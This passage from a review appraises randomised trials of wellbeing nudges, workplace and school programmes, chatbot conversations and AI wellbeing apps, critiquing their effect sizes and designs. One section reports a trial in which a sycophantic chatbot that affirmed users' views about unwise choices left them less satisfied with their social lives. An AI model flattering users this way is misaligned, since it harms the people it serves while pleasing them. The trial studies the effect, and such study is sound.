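A megastudy of exercise, which Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, is more informative about habits. According to *Megastudies*, a review article on vaccine hesitancy, 30 scientists from 15 American universities worked in small teams to design 54 programmes, one of them a placebo, for 61,293 members of a gym chain. Each programme lasted four weeks, and most combined reminders, help with planning and small payments for each visit. The researchers counted visits from the gyms' records. This meets the definition of a megastudy in *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022), which requires a "common, objectively measured outcome", whereas the gratitude megastudy had to rely on what participants said about their mood.

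About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits while they ran, by between 9% and 27%. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* recounts that the best one gave people a reward worth only a few cents for coming back after a missed workout. Because the reward was so small, the money probably mattered less than the encouragement to treat a lapse as temporary. Picking the best of 53 results favours lucky ones, so that programme's true advantage is probably somewhat smaller than 27%.

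Only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. If none of the 53 had lasting effects, we would still expect one or two to appear successful by chance. Some of the failures may be due to limited statistical power, since an effect that partly persists is harder to detect than the original one. But the participants were unusually promising, because they already belonged to a gym and had signed up for a free programme to help them exercise more. An assistant that suggests a run to someone who has shown no interest in running has a harder task and no money to offer.

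Public health professors, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how well each programme would work. They were far too optimistic and did not identify the programmes that worked best.

Most forecasters in DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper also overestimated the nudge units' results, but the average forecast from people who ran nudges for a living was almost exactly right. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gym study. Someone who has seen dozens of her own trials produce small effects learns what to expect from the average nudge, but predicting which of 53 will do best is harder. A company choosing between two versions of a wellbeing prompt therefore has good reason to test them, even if its staff feel sure which is better.

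### Wellness programmes at work

Many American employers offer programmes that encourage staff to exercise, eat well and manage stress. Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker tested one at a chain of warehouse stores with about 33,000 employees, and published the results in *JAMA* in 2019. They randomly chose 20 of 160 worksites to get the programme. After 18 months, employees at those sites were more likely to say that they exercised regularly (by 8.3 percentage points) and that they were actively managing their weight (by 13.6 points). But the researchers found no significant differences in blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, health spending, absence from work or job performance.

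The results have two plausible explanations. Employees may have changed their habits, but too little or too recently to affect their blood pressure. Or they may have learned from the programme what a healthy person is supposed to say. We can't tell from the results which is right, although a follow-up at three years found much the same pattern, so "too recently" is less convincing. For an AI company, the trial is a warning against relying on users' own reports that a wellbeing feature has changed their behaviour.

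The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, by Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif, randomised individuals. Nearly 5,000 University of Illinois employees agreed to take part, and the researchers invited about two thirds of them to join a programme of health screening and wellness activities. During the first year, the invitation had no significant effect on medical spending, health behaviours, productivity or self-rated health. But it made people more likely to have had a health screening and to believe their employer cared about health and safety.

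The study also shows how earlier researchers could have concluded that these programmes work. Among the invited employees, those who took part visited the campus gym more and had lower medical bills than those who didn't. A researcher with only that comparison would have thought the programme was a success. But the participants had been healthier and cheaper to insure before it began, and the randomised comparison showed that the programme hadn't made them so. Anyone who judges an assistant's suggestion to take a break by comparing users who accept it with users who dismiss it would make the same error.

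### Mindfulness and emotional skills in schools

The MYRIAD trial is the largest test of mindfulness lessons in early adolescence. It randomly assigned 85 British schools, with 8,376 pupils aged about 11 to 14, either to continue their usual social and emotional teaching or to include ten mindfulness lessons. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reported that after one year the lessons had not improved any of the three main outcomes, which were risk of depression, social and behavioural functioning, and wellbeing. Pupils who had the lessons did slightly worse on a few secondary measures, including self-reported hyperactivity and symptoms of panic.

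Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, followed the pupils up again after two years or more. The small harms had disappeared. The researchers analysed two groups of schools separately, and in the larger group, pupils in the mindfulness schools scored 1.0 point higher on wellbeing, or about 0.1 standard deviations. But this was the only significant result among 16 comparisons on the main measures and their subscales, which is about what chance would produce. It was no longer significant when the researchers counted only pupils with complete data. Because of the pandemic, only 42% of pupils in the larger group had given follow-up answers.

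Teachers gave about nine of the ten lessons on average and followed the curriculum closely, so poor delivery doesn't explain the disappointing results. But between 70% and 90% of pupils said they had practised outside lessons no more than three times, and about half had reservations about the course. Some found it boring, felt incompetent at it or disliked being prompted to notice difficult thoughts. The comparison schools were also already teaching emotional skills, which made a benefit harder to show. The trial shows that mindfulness lessons add little to such teaching, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do in a school that had none.

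Teachers did a little better than their pupils. In the larger group of schools, staff in the mindfulness arm reported less stress after two years and rated the school atmosphere more highly. Their schools had nominated them, but they consented to take part and could learn mindfulness themselves before teaching it, so they were closer to volunteers than the pupils were. This is only weak evidence that willing participants benefit more, because half the teachers were missing at follow-up, everyone knew which programme their school had, and the reduction in stress was not significant among teachers with complete data.

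An Australian trial of the WISE Teens programme found clearer harm. Harvey and colleagues (2023) gave over a thousand young teenagers either eight weeks of lessons based on dialectical behaviour therapy or their ordinary classes. Clinicians developed this therapy for people with severe difficulty controlling their emotions, and the lessons taught some of its skills to everyone. Right after the course, pupils who had taken it reported more depression and anxiety, and worse relationships with their parents, than the others did. Most of these differences faded over the following months, but relationships with parents were still worse. Pupils who practised more at home did better, which could mean that the skills help those who use them or that pupils who were doing well found it easier to practise.

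It isn't clear how common such harm is. Jones and colleagues cite a review in which about 9% of school trials of mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy reported at least one negative outcome, often in a subgroup such as younger pupils or those with existing difficulties. Chance alone could produce a figure that high, since a programme with no effect, tested on ten independent outcomes, has a 22% chance of looking significantly worse on at least one. The figure could also be too low, because researchers who want a programme to succeed may not look hard for harm or report it when they find it.

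### Why unsought help can do nothing or harm

The most obvious reason is that people who didn't ask for a programme often don't do it. A therapy patient has chosen to spend an hour a week on her problem, while a 12-year-old does mindfulness because it is on the school timetable. Motivation seems to matter even for nudges that require little effort. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines baseline motivation as one reason why nudges have smaller effects at scale, along with substitution, in which people do more of the encouraged activity but less of something similar. For example, a user who goes for an evening walk at an assistant's suggestion may skip the football practice she would otherwise have gone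 to.

Many people in a whole population also have little to gain from a wellbeing programme. If a pupil is rarely anxious, a course on anxiety can't lower her score much. It can still take up her time, and in nearly a quarter of the participating MYRIAD classes, mindfulness replaced the existing emotional teaching.

Jones and colleagues discuss two ways these programmes might harm pupils. Lessons about feelings may lead vulnerable pupils to pay more attention to their distress without giving them enough help to manage it, though the researchers consider the evidence for this weak. A standard course may also be a bad fit for pupils with unusual or serious problems, who need individual support. In MYRIAD, pupils at higher risk of mental health problems engaged less with the lessons. A third possibility is that pupils are discouraged when the techniques don't work for them. A pupil who is told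 that breathing exercises calm people down, and finds that they don't calm her, may conclude that something is wrong with her.

A trial can easily miss this kind of harm because benefits to some people cancel it out. If a share p of a population gains b standard deviations and everyone else loses h, the average effect is

p × b − (1 − p) × h.

Suppose a quarter of users gain 0.2 from a prompt and the rest lose 0.05, perhaps because it irritates them or makes them dwell on a bad day. The average effect is 0.0125, too small for even a trial of MYRIAD's size to detect, although the prompt has left three in four users slightly worse off. Subgroup analysis can reveal such a pattern, but it requires very large samples, and researchers who test many subgroups will find some false patterns. These numbers are invented, and no trial has yet shown a split like this for wellbeing prompts.

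Jones and colleagues defend universal programmes in general, arguing that small effects per pupil can add up to a large benefit for the population and that people shouldn't overgeneralise from limited evidence of harm. The first point is correct when the average effect is positive, as they believe it is for well-run social and emotional teaching. It doesn't support mindfulness lessons like those tested in MYRIAD, which they advise against for this age group. A tiny average harm from an assistant's prompts would add up just as quickly as a tiny benefit, and a developer can't learn from trials on volunteers which to expect when the assistant raises the subject itself.

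## Randomised trials of general-purpose chatbots

Trials of gratitude lists and school lessons provide only indirect evidence about advice from an AI assistant. Since 2025, researchers have also randomised what people discuss with chatbots, how the chatbots behave and whether people use them at all. Many participants say they act on a chatbot's advice, but the trials so far show little sign that this leaves them better off. In two trials, people who used AI more ended up lonelier.

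### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the trial that most resembles an ordinary request for advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Participants picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation, and most of them then discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model could see the participant's demographic details and answers. This gave eight groups, and a ninth talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests instead.

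About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. The rate was 77.7% when the model had their personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. The researchers used language models to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. Over 60% of people reported following even advice graded high on these measures, so they don't seem to have been more cautious when more was at stake.

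These rates may overstate the chatbot's influence, because 59.5% of the hobby group, who hadn't brought it a problem, also said they had followed its advice. Some participants may have counted a vague effort as following the advice, and someone told to see more of her friends may already have been planning to. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups doesn't isolate the chatbot's influence either, since the two groups got different advice. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is a modest sign that the model did more than endorse their existing plans.

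Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Luettgau and colleagues write in the abstract that advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this is relative to the hobby chat, which cheered people up. It is less clear from the paper whether the advice made anyone feel worse than before.

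The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether talking to one is better than not doing so. If any friendly 20-minute conversation helped people equally, the two groups would have the same outcomes. Wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely, but without a group that had no conversation, we can't know how wellbeing would have changed anyway.

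The hobby group's advice also makes a benefit harder to see. Suppose that following any advice from a chatbot raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and that one unit of the combined score is about one standard deviation, as is usual for scores of this kind. The groups would then differ by only

(0.756 − 0.595) × 0.2 ≈ 0.03,

which is inside the interval. So the trial is compatible with the advice having done some good. It does count against the more natural idea that advice about a real problem helps much more than advice about a hobby. If the first were worth 0.2 and the second 0.1, the gap would be about 0.09, well outside the interval.

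At the follow-up, people who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, by 0.11, but the hobby group showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better later. The Illinois wellness study had the same problem, because the employees who took part had been healthier to begin with.

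Personalisation was the only AI feature favoured in a randomised comparison. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had information about them scored 0.05 higher than people whose chatbot didn't, but this only brought them level with the hobby group.

The trial found little harm, but a separate model checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, a safeguard that Luettgau and colleagues call non-standard. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The participants were also a general sample who had a single conversation, so the result is weak evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for months. In each group, roughly 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety between the first survey and the follow-up. The figures were much the same in the advice and hobby groups, but a company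 that saw only the advice group's might have blamed the advice.

### A daily personal conversation for 28 days

A French trial involved a far larger commitment and had a worse result. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual, including with any AI they already used. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

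The people asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. Yet Osmonbekov reports that they rated the conversations as pleasant. A company that only asked its users whether they had enjoyed a chat would therefore have missed these effects.

The researchers predicted little in advance about the direction of the results. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan* gives one argument that the conversations would help people make sense of their feelings and another that they would encourage rumination, or going over the same worries without resolving them. It also fixes the outcomes, corrects for testing several of them, and compares participants by assigned group, whether or not they followed instructions. This makes it hard to attribute the results to selective analysis.

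The abstract calls the effects of the conversations "consistently adverse" but doesn't give their size, and in a sample this large even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. The researchers planned for 20% of participants to drop out. If that happened, about 9,900 remained, and a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be significant. On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, that is less than a tenth of a point. The true effects may be considerably larger, but statistical significance alone doesn't show that.

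Uneven dropout could also distort estimates of very small effects. If an extra 4% of the treated group left, and those people were one standard deviation less lonely than average, the rest would appear about 0.04 standard deviations lonelier even if nobody's loneliness had changed. The researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups in a 1,000-person pilot, and they planned to check for this problem in the main trial.

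Participants privately counted the days on which they had talked to an AI about personal matters, and the researchers never saw the conversations. According to the abstract, the request raised social and emotional use of AI "substantially". Some people in the treated group presumably ignored the request, and some in the control group were already having such conversations. The effect on someone who went from no conversations to one a day is therefore probably larger than the difference between the groups.

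The biggest limitation is that the control group had no task. The treated group spent a month talking about their experiences, feelings and concerns every day, and keeping a diary might have had the same effect. Louis Fréget told Fortune he could imagine an AI conversation reinforcing grievances or prolonging rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call somebody. This is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems. Demand effects seem a less likely explanation. People asked to do something daily for their wellbeing usually guess that it is supposed to help, which would bias their answers toward benefit, and the number of dinners eaten alone is harder to distort than a mood rating.

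### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who reviewed the evidence for popular happiness advice, also helped run a preregistered chatbot trial with 296 first-semester university students (*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, a third of the students texted another first-year student picked at random, a third texted a chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media reports that the researchers told Sam to "listen actively and show empathy" and to help the student navigate college. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was Sam or a person.

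Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Users of the chatbot, Sam, felt less negative right after chatting, but by the end of the trial they were about as lonely as the students who kept a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that Sam didn't reduce loneliness because a chatbot gives people no chance to offer support in return. The trial didn't test that explanation. Another possibility is that the students with human partners may have benefited from the start of a friendship rather than from the texting.

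The trial is too small to show that Sam had no effect. With about 99 people per group, the standard error of a comparison is around 0.14 standard deviations, so a true benefit of 0.2 would reach significance less than a third of the time. This ignores any precision gained by adjusting for students' initial loneliness. Press accounts disagree about whether Sam's users improved. Gizmodo mentions "some improvement", while PsyPost reports no drop in loneliness.

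An assistant could respond to this result by encouraging lonely students to text someone instead of keeping them company itself. But the researchers found each student a partner who had agreed to reply. An assistant that only suggests messaging a classmate leaves the user to do the hardest part, which is finding someone who will reply.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave 981 people a chatbot to talk to every day for four weeks. They randomised how people talked to it (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked). At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the randomised differences had a significant effect on any of these outcomes.

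As in the UK advice trial, everyone used a chatbot, so these comparisons can't show whether using one is good or bad for people. They also can't rule out modest differences between formats or topics. With about 327 people per format, the standard error is roughly 0.08, and a trial of that size will often miss an effect smaller than 0.2.

In the trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This finding is observational, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to be a heavy user. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week will probably both chat more and finish the month lonelier, whatever effect the chatbot has.

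The same trial provides better evidence on preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed it and found that daily conversations made people keener to discuss personal issues with an AI and less keen to discuss them with a human, but only when the conversations were personal.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. AI support got higher ratings than human support only among people who had said they preferred AI. This matters for wellbeing nudges because someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet hasn't chosen it for emotional support.

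### Changing the chatbot or taking it away

More recent trials have varied the chatbot's personality or removed AI altogether. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. The 2,028 participants, all UK adults, each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the rest debated British politics.

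At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was four points. Over the same period, users of the warmer versions became more attached and said they would be sadder to stop. Their emotional health was no better than that of people using the colder versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small benefit from warmth.

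The topic did affect emotional health, which was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of personal conversations than after a month of political ones. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. Relative to them, the political group had improved by 0.09 standard deviations and the personal group had hardly changed, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise who had one conversation and who had a month of them. The interval printed for the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. It's also not obvious why discussing politics with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

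Flattery had a clearer downside. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about situations in which they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people. They felt better after their conversations than users of the other two chatbots, but the researchers found no difference between the three styles in general emotional wellbeing. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three,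 so letting users pick their favourite style wouldn't solve the problem.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 assistant sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. During the two weeks, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. They found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing at either point.

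In written answers, some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe. About 42% reported that their social interactions had improved, and a similar share reported little or no change. Zhao and colleagues think assistants may displace small everyday exchanges with other people, even when people don't use them for company.

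The trial has several weaknesses. An effect of 0.10 is small, and with a p-value of .028 the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who value it most. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey of the intervention period, against 74% in the one-day group. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for this difference, but adjustments can't account for every reason people leave. About 81% of those who finished in the 14-day group had stayed off AI completely. People paid to give something up may well look for signs that it was good for them.

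In Zhao and colleagues' data, the time people spent on AI each day didn't predict how much their loneliness fell when they stopped using it. This bears on the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because if spending more time with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The age of people's accounts did predict the fall in loneliness, perhaps because AI had become a larger part of long-time users' routines.

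### Trials that found benefits

Several studies have reported benefits, mostly over short periods or with other products. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely right after talking to an AI companion, and that this kept happening over a week of use. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' trial, where Sam also improved students' mood straight away. People can feel less lonely after each session without becoming less lonely in general.

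*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) is closer to the subject of wellbeing nudges, because its participants wrote about gratitude with help from an AI. Across all four versions of the task, their life satisfaction rose by 1.44 points, or 0.38 standard deviations. But this result compares people before and after writing, and no group did a different task, so the rise includes demand effects and any natural recovery. The 0.38 is also based on the standard deviation of people's changes instead of their scores, so it isn't comparable with the values of d elsewhere in this literature.

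Apps designed for wellbeing have done better in some randomised trials, such as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), but they give people a structured programme, which a general-purpose assistant normally doesn't.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the larger or longer trials. The results describe the people who used AI in the way shown in the third column.

| Trial | People | Use of AI | Comparison | Result |
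|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK advice trial | 2,302 | One 20-minute talk about a problem | Talk about hobbies with the same model | No difference in wellbeing after 2–3 weeks |
| French trial | 12,365 | Daily personal talks for 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |
| Student trial | 296 | Daily texts for two weeks | One-sentence journal | No difference in loneliness |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | 981 | Daily talks for four weeks | Other formats and topics | No significant differences |
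| Warm and cold models | 2,028 | Weekday talks on personal topics for four weeks | Talks about politics | Emotional health 0.06 lower |
| Sycophantic model | 1,364 | 12 talks over three weeks | Neutral model | Satisfaction with social life 0.20 lower |
| Abstention trial | 625 | Usual use, apart from one day | No AI for 14 days | Loneliness 0.10 higher |

The choice of comparison group probably explains the differences in results more than any other factor. The two trials that compared using AI more with using it less, in France and among ChatGPT users, both found that using it more made people lonelier. Trials that compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another mostly found small differences or none. This could be because talking to a chatbot takes some time and attention away from other people whatever the topic, which would affect both groups in a trial where everyone has a chatbot.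 However, only two trials compared more use with less, and neither gave its comparison group a different daily activity.

Dose may matter too. A single 20-minute conversation had no detectable effect after a few weeks, while a month of daily conversations apparently did. But the French trial differs from the UK advice trial in its control group as well as its length, so we can't attribute the difference in results to dose. A trial that assigned people to no conversations, one, five or 20 would isolate the effect of dose.

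The choice of outcome matters because mood immediately after a chat and loneliness weeks later can move in different directions. Conversations about personal topics also seem to have slightly worse results than those about hobbies or politics on the measures used in the UK trials. Someone who spends 20 minutes talking about a problem at work is likely to feel worse than someone who spends that time talking about gardening, and this would probably also be true with a human listener.

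Most of the trials tested old models. The UK advice trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the sycophancy trial used the November 2024 version, and Llama 3.1 is from the same year. By late 2026, OpenAI's public models belonged to the GPT-6 family. Newer models may give better advice or be better at persuading people to take it, and we can't infer from these trials how either would affect wellbeing. But old models don't explain the worst results, because the French participants used tools of their choice in early 2026 and Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up the assistants available that summer. Shi and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4o and with Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, though only for five-minute conversations.

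None of these trials randomised whether an assistant suggested a wellbeing exercise to someone who hadn't asked for one, but the advice-following rates allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If 75.6% of users followed a suggestion to do an exercise with an effect of d = 0.2, and none would have done it otherwise, the average benefit would be d = 0.15. If the suggestion changed the behaviour of only 16% of users, the gap between the advice and hobby groups, the benefit would be d = 0.03. Even that may be optimistic for an unrequested nudge, since people in the UK trial chose the area of life they wanted to discuss and spent 20 minutes on it.

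## Trials of apps built to improve wellbeing

Wellbeing apps come closer to nudging than general-purpose assistants, which mostly respond to whatever users bring up. The apps choose an exercise, prompt people to do it and often prompt them again the next day. Researchers have compared these apps with waiting lists, free websites and ChatGPT. The participants had signed up for a study, usually one about wellbeing, so the results probably overstate how well an assistant's unrequested suggestions would work.

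### Exercises prompted during the day

Psychologists have tested this kind of prompt without AI, using phone apps and diaries that remind people to do a short exercise during daily life. *Positive changes in daily life?* pooled 16 controlled studies of these "ecological momentary interventions", with 3,397 participants and an average age of about 22. The programmes lasted one to eight weeks, and about half of them taught mindfulness.

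By the end of the programmes, the average effect on wellbeing was g = 0.10, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.27. The effects on quality of life (−0.09) and negative feelings (−0.05) were also indistinguishable from zero. Positive feelings improved most, by 0.29, but the interval just reaches zero. The reviewers call both this result and a further wellbeing gain of 0.21 between the end of the programmes and a later follow-up "clinically significant" because they exceed 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. The label is confusing because it normally refers to a change big enough to matter to a patient, and an estimate whose interval includes zero doesn't establish a change of any size.

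More than half of the participants in the wellbeing estimate came from one trial, which taught teenagers life skills such as self-management. The estimate therefore depends partly on a programme quite unlike a gratitude prompt. Effects also varied between studies (τ ≈ 0.17), so the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.44.

Digital programmes look better when the control group is on a waiting list. *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions* reviewed 35 trials in which participants' average age was under 35, and pooled the 18 with enough data. Some control groups waited, and others did something else on a screen, such as watching videos or keeping a neutral diary. The table shows the average benefit for four outcomes.

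| Outcome | Compared with a waiting list | Compared with another digital activity | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | 0.57 | 0.09 | .40 |
| Negative mood | 0.46 | 0.20 | .03 |
| Stress | 0.44 | 0.16 | .35 |
| Cognitive biases, such as self-criticism | 0.80 | 0.41 | .54 |

Only the difference for negative mood is statistically significant, and the four rows aren't independent because the same trials contribute to several of them. But all four differences are in the same direction, as was the result for mindset described earlier. For prompted exercises in a general population, a developer could reasonably start by assuming an effect of 0.1 to 0.2, which is close to the estimate for brief exercises that people do on their own.

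The same review reports a small-to-medium effect for writing down three good things or three funny things. All eight results behind that estimate come from one trial, whose control group wrote about early memories. The estimate for wellbeing is also negative (−0.21), which would mean the exercise made people worse off if it is on the same scale as the review's other wellbeing outcomes. The minus sign may be an error, but as it stands the figure doesn't support the exercise. The reviewers also found that 31 of the 35 trials didn't fully report harms, so the literature can't show that digital programmes are harmless.

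### A gratitude app for students

In *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention’s Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students*, Fuller, Marin-Dragu and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to a daily gratitude nudge. They gave about half of 120 Canadian students an app that prompted them every day for three weeks to do one of five exercises: writing in a journal, photographing things they were grateful for, imagining them, talking about them aloud or listening to a guided meditation. Both groups also had a second app that recorded sleep, movement and screen time in the background. Fuller and colleagues describe this as an active control, but students didn't have to do anything with the second app, so the comparison is closer to no treatment.

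Fuller and colleagues measured symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress rather than happiness. In the full sample, the gratitude app had no significant effect, and the estimate slightly favored the controls (d = 0.16, interval −0.26 to 0.58). But among the 56 students who started with at least moderate symptoms, those with the app improved more than the controls, by d = 0.68. They conclude that the app can help distressed students.

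They may be right, but only 39 of those 56 students completed the final survey. With so few people, an effect has to be about 0.65 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant estimate is probably too large. If the distressed students benefited while the sample as a whole did not, the less distressed students must also have done worse with the app than without it, perhaps by more than half a standard deviation. The paper doesn't discuss this. It hints that a prompt can help some users and make others worse off, though the trial is far too small to establish that.

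Students in the gratitude group could ignore the notifications, and many did. About 77% opened the app at least once, and they used it on nine of the 21 days on average. How often they used it didn't predict how much they improved.

### Flourish

Flourish, an app launched in 2024, has a language-model chatbot called Sunnie, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the time of the trial. Sunnie asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and recommends an activity, such as the three good things exercise, complimenting a friend or walking in nature. The app can also send daily reminders, and it rewards use with badges and streaks.

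*AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a preregistered trial in which 486 students at two American universities and a community college got either the app or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. The researchers asked the app group to use it at least two days a week. Compared with the waiting-list group, these students gained in positive feelings, belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. Their mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of psychological wellbeing) held steady while the waiting-list group's declined. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability. The abstract also lists closeness to the community among the gains, but that result wasn't statistically significant (p = .07).

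The gains were small. The gap in positive feelings between the two groups widened by 0.22 points every two weeks, or 0.66 over the trial. The measure had a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the effect was roughly d = 0.2. Comparing the groups directly in the final week gives a somewhat larger effect of 0.33.

Six of the eight main measures improved significantly, but with p-values between .020 and .047. None of these improvements would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about .006. This correction is rather strict for measures that overlap this much, and the final-week difference in positive feelings (p = .002) would meet it. Still, a modest general shift toward more positive answers fits the results better than separate effects on belonging, resilience and mindfulness do.

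The trial can't show whether the app's content caused that improvement. The researchers told students in the treatment group that they would be using a "science-based well-being app", while the control group got nothing new. The researchers acknowledge that expectations may explain some of the results. As partial reassurance, they report that 58% of participants mentioned better wellbeing when asked an open question about using the app. But these participants also knew what the app was for, so their comments do little to rule out the effect of expectations.

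The result for loneliness is more interesting because it is the opposite of the result in the large French trial, where people who had daily AI conversations became lonelier. Neither trial gave its control group anything to do, so that weakness can't explain the difference. The makers of Flourish designed Sunnie to send people back to their friends and communities, and students used the app for only about five to 20 minutes a week. Either of these could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that new students were making friends anyway and the app merely encouraged them to notice it.

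Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three ran recruitment and data collection at the colleges and declared no conflicts. The team published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis. The paper reports that students used the app an average of 3.5 days a week, but its own numbers for each two-week period imply about 2.6. Both figures are based on students' own reports.

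### Chatbots compared with websites and with ChatGPT

Comparing a chatbot with a free website is a stricter test than comparing it with a waiting list. *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, 2024) describes a trial of Zenny, a chatbot that contacted people on WhatsApp every day for a month. Zenny followed a script rather than generating its own replies, and offered 40 short modules on topics such as relaxation, goals and relationships. The trial recruited 1,345 American adults, mostly through Facebook advertisements. The control group got links to three free wellness websites.

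Wellbeing rose by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the chatbot group and by 5.6 in the website group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 3 points, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations either way. If the statistical model handled the missing answers correctly, the trial was large enough to provide evidence against more than a small advantage for the chatbot.

Foran concludes that the chatbot was as effective as the websites. The data are equally compatible with neither having any effect, because no group went without help and both rises could be natural recovery. Only 375 of the 949 people in the chatbot group engaged with Zenny in the first month, and those who chatted with it did so on about four days.

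People who chatted on more days improved more, but neither the number of messages people sent nor the number of modules they completed predicted improvement. Foran writes that engagement "played a crucial role in driving change", though people whose lives are improving may find it easier to keep chatting.

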